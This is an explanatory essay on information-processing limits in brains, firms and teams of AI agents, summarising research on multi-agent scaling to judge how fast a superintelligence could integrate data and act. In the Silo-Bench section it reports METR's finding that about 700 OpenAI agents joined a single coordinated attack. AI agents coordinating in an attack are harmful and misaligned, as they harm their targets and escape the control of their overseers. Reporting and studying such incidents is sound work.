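*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates how much information human behaviour carries per second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Other skills give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded memorises its position in about five and a half seconds, which is roughly 12 bits per second.

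The senses take in about a billion bits per second, or 100 million times as much. Nearly all of that information has no effect on what a person chooses to do. A brain would be overloaded if every bit had to influence its next action, but brains discard or compress most of their input early. They are therefore a good counterexample to the premise of full integration.

The figure is a rate, so it doesn't measure how long a person takes to respond. Choosing between braking and swerving is a one-bit decision, and a person can make it in well under a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the figure also ignores the constant adjustments that keep a person upright and moving. Including them would raise it, but most of these adjustments happen without deliberate thought, so they are further evidence that a body doesn't have to wait for its slowest processes.

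Zheng and Meister explain people's single line of thought much as Wolfram does. They suggest that the earliest nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food and away from danger, and that people may still think as if choosing one path at a time. They also point out that ten bits per second is enough for people because their surroundings change slowly. A computer that trades shares or defends a network against other computers may have to deal with much faster changes.

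Reflexes let the body act without involving the whole brain. When a doctor taps the tendon below someone's knee, a signal travels to the spinal cord and straight back to the thigh muscle, which starts to respond within about 30 milliseconds, while a deliberate response to a sound or a light takes about 200. The spinal cord also starts to pull a hand away from a hot pan before the person feels pain.

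Letting go of a hot pan by reflex can be a mistake, for example if the pan contains dinner. But a cook who knows that the handle is hot can prepare to hold on, because the brain, though too slow to take part in the reflex itself, can weaken it in advance. Designers of layered machines use the same arrangement when they let slow parts set the goals of fast ones.

### Adding up numbers in an office

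In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner used a simple mathematical model to study how quickly an organisation can add up N numbers. The organisation's members can be people or computers. In each unit of time, a member can add either one new number or one colleague's total to its own running total.

Suppose an office must add up 1,024 sales figures, and each clerk can add one figure per minute. A single clerk needs 1,024 minutes. With 512 clerks, the work goes as follows:

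1. Each clerk adds up two figures, which takes two minutes and leaves 512 totals.
2. Half of the clerks each take over a colleague's total and add it to their own. After the third minute there are 256 totals.
3. They repeat this until one total is left, which takes eight more minutes.

The office finishes after 11 minutes. For P clerks who share the figures equally, when P is a power of two, the time in minutes is

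N/P + log₂ P

| Clerks | Adding their own figures | Combining totals | Minutes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 128 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Hiring more than 512 clerks doesn't help, because a clerk can combine only two totals per minute, so the number of totals can at best halve each minute. The shortest possible time is therefore 1 + log₂ N minutes, even if clerks work for nothing. Delay grows with the amount of data, as the argument for a slow superintelligence requires, but very slowly. An office with enough clerks needs 11 minutes for about a thousand figures, 21 for a million and 31 for a billion.

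Messages also take time to travel, which the model doesn't include. If neighbours combine their totals first, only the last few handovers have to cross the whole system. On a fibre network spanning the Earth, the total travel time for all the handovers would be less than a second.

The slow growth depends on the sum of 500 figures being a single number, which takes no longer to read than one figure. Suppose the clerks were instead combining witness statements that nobody could shorten without losing something important. The last clerk would have to read half of all the statements, the one before a quarter of them, and so on, so the office would take about as long as a single clerk working alone. An organisation can combine vast amounts of data quickly only if its members can summarise well, and most real information is harder to summarise than sales figures but easier than these witness statements.

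### Who decides in a firm

A firm needs to act on its sales figures, but they may be out of date by the time the total reaches head office. Van Zandt and Radner (2001), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied an organisation that keeps making decisions as new data arrive. If it combines more data for each decision, it takes longer and has to rely on older data. This can make a large organisation less efficient than a small one, but not necessarily, because the large one can choose to use less data and decide sooner. It loses the advantage of size only to the extent that its decisions need data from everywhere.

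Firms can also let local managers decide. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion and colleagues, 2021) compares how firms in ten countries coped with the recession of 2008 and 2009. In the industries that suffered most, firms that had already given more power to their plant managers did better than centralised ones. This fits the idea that local information matters more when conditions change quickly. But the firms had chosen their own structures, and the researchers measured performance, not how long decisions took.

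Delegation helps less when the units of a firm depend on one another. Dessein, Lo and Minami (2022), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, studied managers in a large retail company. Where units had little need to coordinate, managers who saw their local market as more volatile tended to have more freedom to decide. When the need to coordinate was great, more volatility was associated with more central control. For example, if two shops must charge the same price, neither can change it alone to suit its own customers. A rapidly changing world is therefore not always a reason to let the parts act alone.

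Kathleen Eisenhardt examined eight computer companies in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). The executives who decided fastest used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. They followed current figures closely, so they were already prepared when they had to decide, and they asked for advice first from everyone and then from one or two experienced colleagues. Eight companies are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that using more information doesn't have to slow a decision down.

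A firm's hierarchy adds delay because each manager can supervise only a limited number of people. If a company has 10,000 workers and each manager can supervise ten people, a worker's question passes through four levels on its way to the top. If each level takes one day in each direction, the answer comes back after eight days. If each manager could supervise a hundred people, there would be two levels and the answer would take four days.

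Genewein and colleagues argue that AI organisations might need fewer levels than human ones, which often have many because people communicate slowly. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. This would probably remove a lot of delay, but the executive would still have to process what the employees tell it. One AI that reads 10,000 reports in sequence is like Radner's single clerk, only much faster. If it divides the reports among many copies of itself, it has rebuilt a hierarchy, although each level might take seconds instead of a day.

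### AI teams with a fixed budget

AI agents can already form small organisations. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares their growth with that of firms, where size brings savings at first and extra costs later. It suggests weighing the benefits and drawbacks of adding one more agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues measured both in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested five designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design could use the same tools and about the same total amount of reasoning, so a team had to divide that reasoning among its agents. The next table gives averages over all the tasks. A turn is one round of reasoning and response by one agent.

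| Design | How the agents communicate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No communication | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Independent | They work separately, and a program joins their answers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | They all debate with one another | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
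| Hybrid | A lead agent directs them, and they also contact each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, the teams that communicated did about as well as one agent but took several times as many turns. The results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Best team, compared with single agent | Worst team, compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
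| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone into place and make the wall. In a centralised team, only the third agent did anything necessary. The first was assigned to research the recipe, which took no time to find, and the second to check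 supplies that all the agents could already see.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues regard this as their most reliable result, and it seems reasonable, because a team has little to add when one agent can do the job. Their full statistical model is weaker as a general law, because it explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. It does correctly predict the best design for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

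The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted formula predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. If the agents work at the same time and share the turns equally, each agent takes about 12 turns in the smaller team and 16 in the larger one. Elapsed time would therefore grow much more slowly than total work.

Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, using more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. But in one of their experiments, which tested up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The conclusion also depends on the budget staying fixed. A superintelligence would normally add computing power as it added parts, so each part would not have to think less.

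### Dividing the work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured elapsed time directly in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave sets of 20 programming jobs to teams of one to five agents. In some sets nearly all the jobs were independent, and in others most had to be done in a certain order. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The speed-ups broadly followed Amdahl's law, with the largest gains on independent jobs and almost none on jobs that had to be done in order. When the agents divided the jobs among themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

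The agents that organised themselves made mistakes that are also common in badly run offices. Two agents would edit the same file and overwrite each other's work, or one would start a job before another had finished the part it depended on. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the jobs were assigned. Larger teams exchanged more messages, some of which were only encouragement, and had more rounds in which an agent sent messages but finished nothing.

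Self-organised teams had one advantage. A faster agent could pick up a slow agent's unfinished jobs, so the average agent waited 1.4 seconds for its slowest teammate instead of 2.6. A designer could combine the two approaches by assigning jobs at the start and reassigning any that run late, much as Google sends a duplicate request when a server is slow to answer.

Other experiments have found that small teams often work best. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but three copies of one Qwen model beat five. These results resemble the pattern described by Gunther's universal scalability law, although Mieczkowski and colleagues leave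 a proper test of it to later research.

A team's total output can rise even as the return per agent falls. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. Doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 cut the efficiency of GPT-5-mini from 95.1% to 30.3%, and that of o3 from 44.6% to 18.4%, but the total output of the competent models generally rose. A system with plenty of computing power might accept such waste if its main goal were total output.

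### Dividing the data

The worry about vast data concerns a different situation, in which no single part of the system can hold all the data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with teams of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data, and the team had to work out an answer that depended on all of it. The agents could decide what to tell each other.

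The easiest tasks were like the work in Radner's office. Finding the largest number in a collection, for example, only requires each agent to report the largest number in its own share. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, teams of 100 agents still succeeded at over 40% of these tasks. The hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data into one list, may require every agent to exchange information with every other, and no team of 50 or more completed any of them.

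Team size affected the success rate far more than task difficulty did. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data had a success rate only about 15 percentage points lower on the hardest tasks than on the easiest. Splitting the data between two agents reduced the success rate by 15% to 49%, depending on the type of task. Splitting it among 50 agents reduced the success rate on the two harder types by 80% to 100%.

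Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents usually obtained enough information but failed to combine it. But part of the failure comes from the scoring, because a task counted as a success only if every agent gave the right answer. If each of 100 agents had an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 37% of the time. On the easiest tasks, for example, 88% of the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents came close to the right answer on average, but the whole team succeeded only 62% of the time.

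Few real tasks require every part of a system to know the final answer. A firm needs one correct total in its accounts, but the clerks who added up the figures don't need to know it. Silo-Bench is therefore good evidence that these models are bad at full integration, but much weaker evidence that a large team can't act. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents had joined a single attack.

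### What copies can share

All three comparisons probably exaggerate how hard it is to share information inside an AI system, because AI systems can copy their programs and memories exactly. A neuron can't send its connections to another neuron, and people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees this second limit as the reason people need teaching, language and institutions such as companies and scientific journals.

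The amounts of data are modest for a data centre. Llama 3 70B would store 328 gigabytes for a million tokens of text, which a link of one terabit per second could carry in 2.6 seconds. Another copy of the model could then continue from exactly where the first stopped. A person reading the same text aloud at 150 words a minute would need about 83 hours, and the listener would forget most of it.

The agents in these experiments had no such link. Like employees, they had to put what they knew into words, and each had to read what the others had written. Kim and colleagues note that models might one day exchange their internal states directly, which could change how teams scale.

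Exact copying doesn't make signals any faster, so a copy on the other side of the Earth starts at least a tenth of a second behind the original. From then on, the two receive different information. They may still predict each other well because they run the same program, but neither has the other's latest observations. Joint planning is so hard to compute because information is split in this way.

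Merging memories is also harder than copying them. If a thousand copies of an AI each spend a day investigating a different question, they can easily send all their records to one copy. That copy must then work through a thousand days of records, or rely on summaries and risk losing an important detail. Averaging what the copies have learned, as DiLoCo does, is only a partial solution. It combines general skills quite well but can't be relied on to preserve a specific fact, such as a telephone number.

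Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form simple, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little. Machines that exchange raw data have less need to form such ideas, and the ease of copying may therefore weaken this useful habit. But a very large system would need short, accurate summaries to combine its information in 31 steps instead of a billion, so its designers might have to train its parts to write them.
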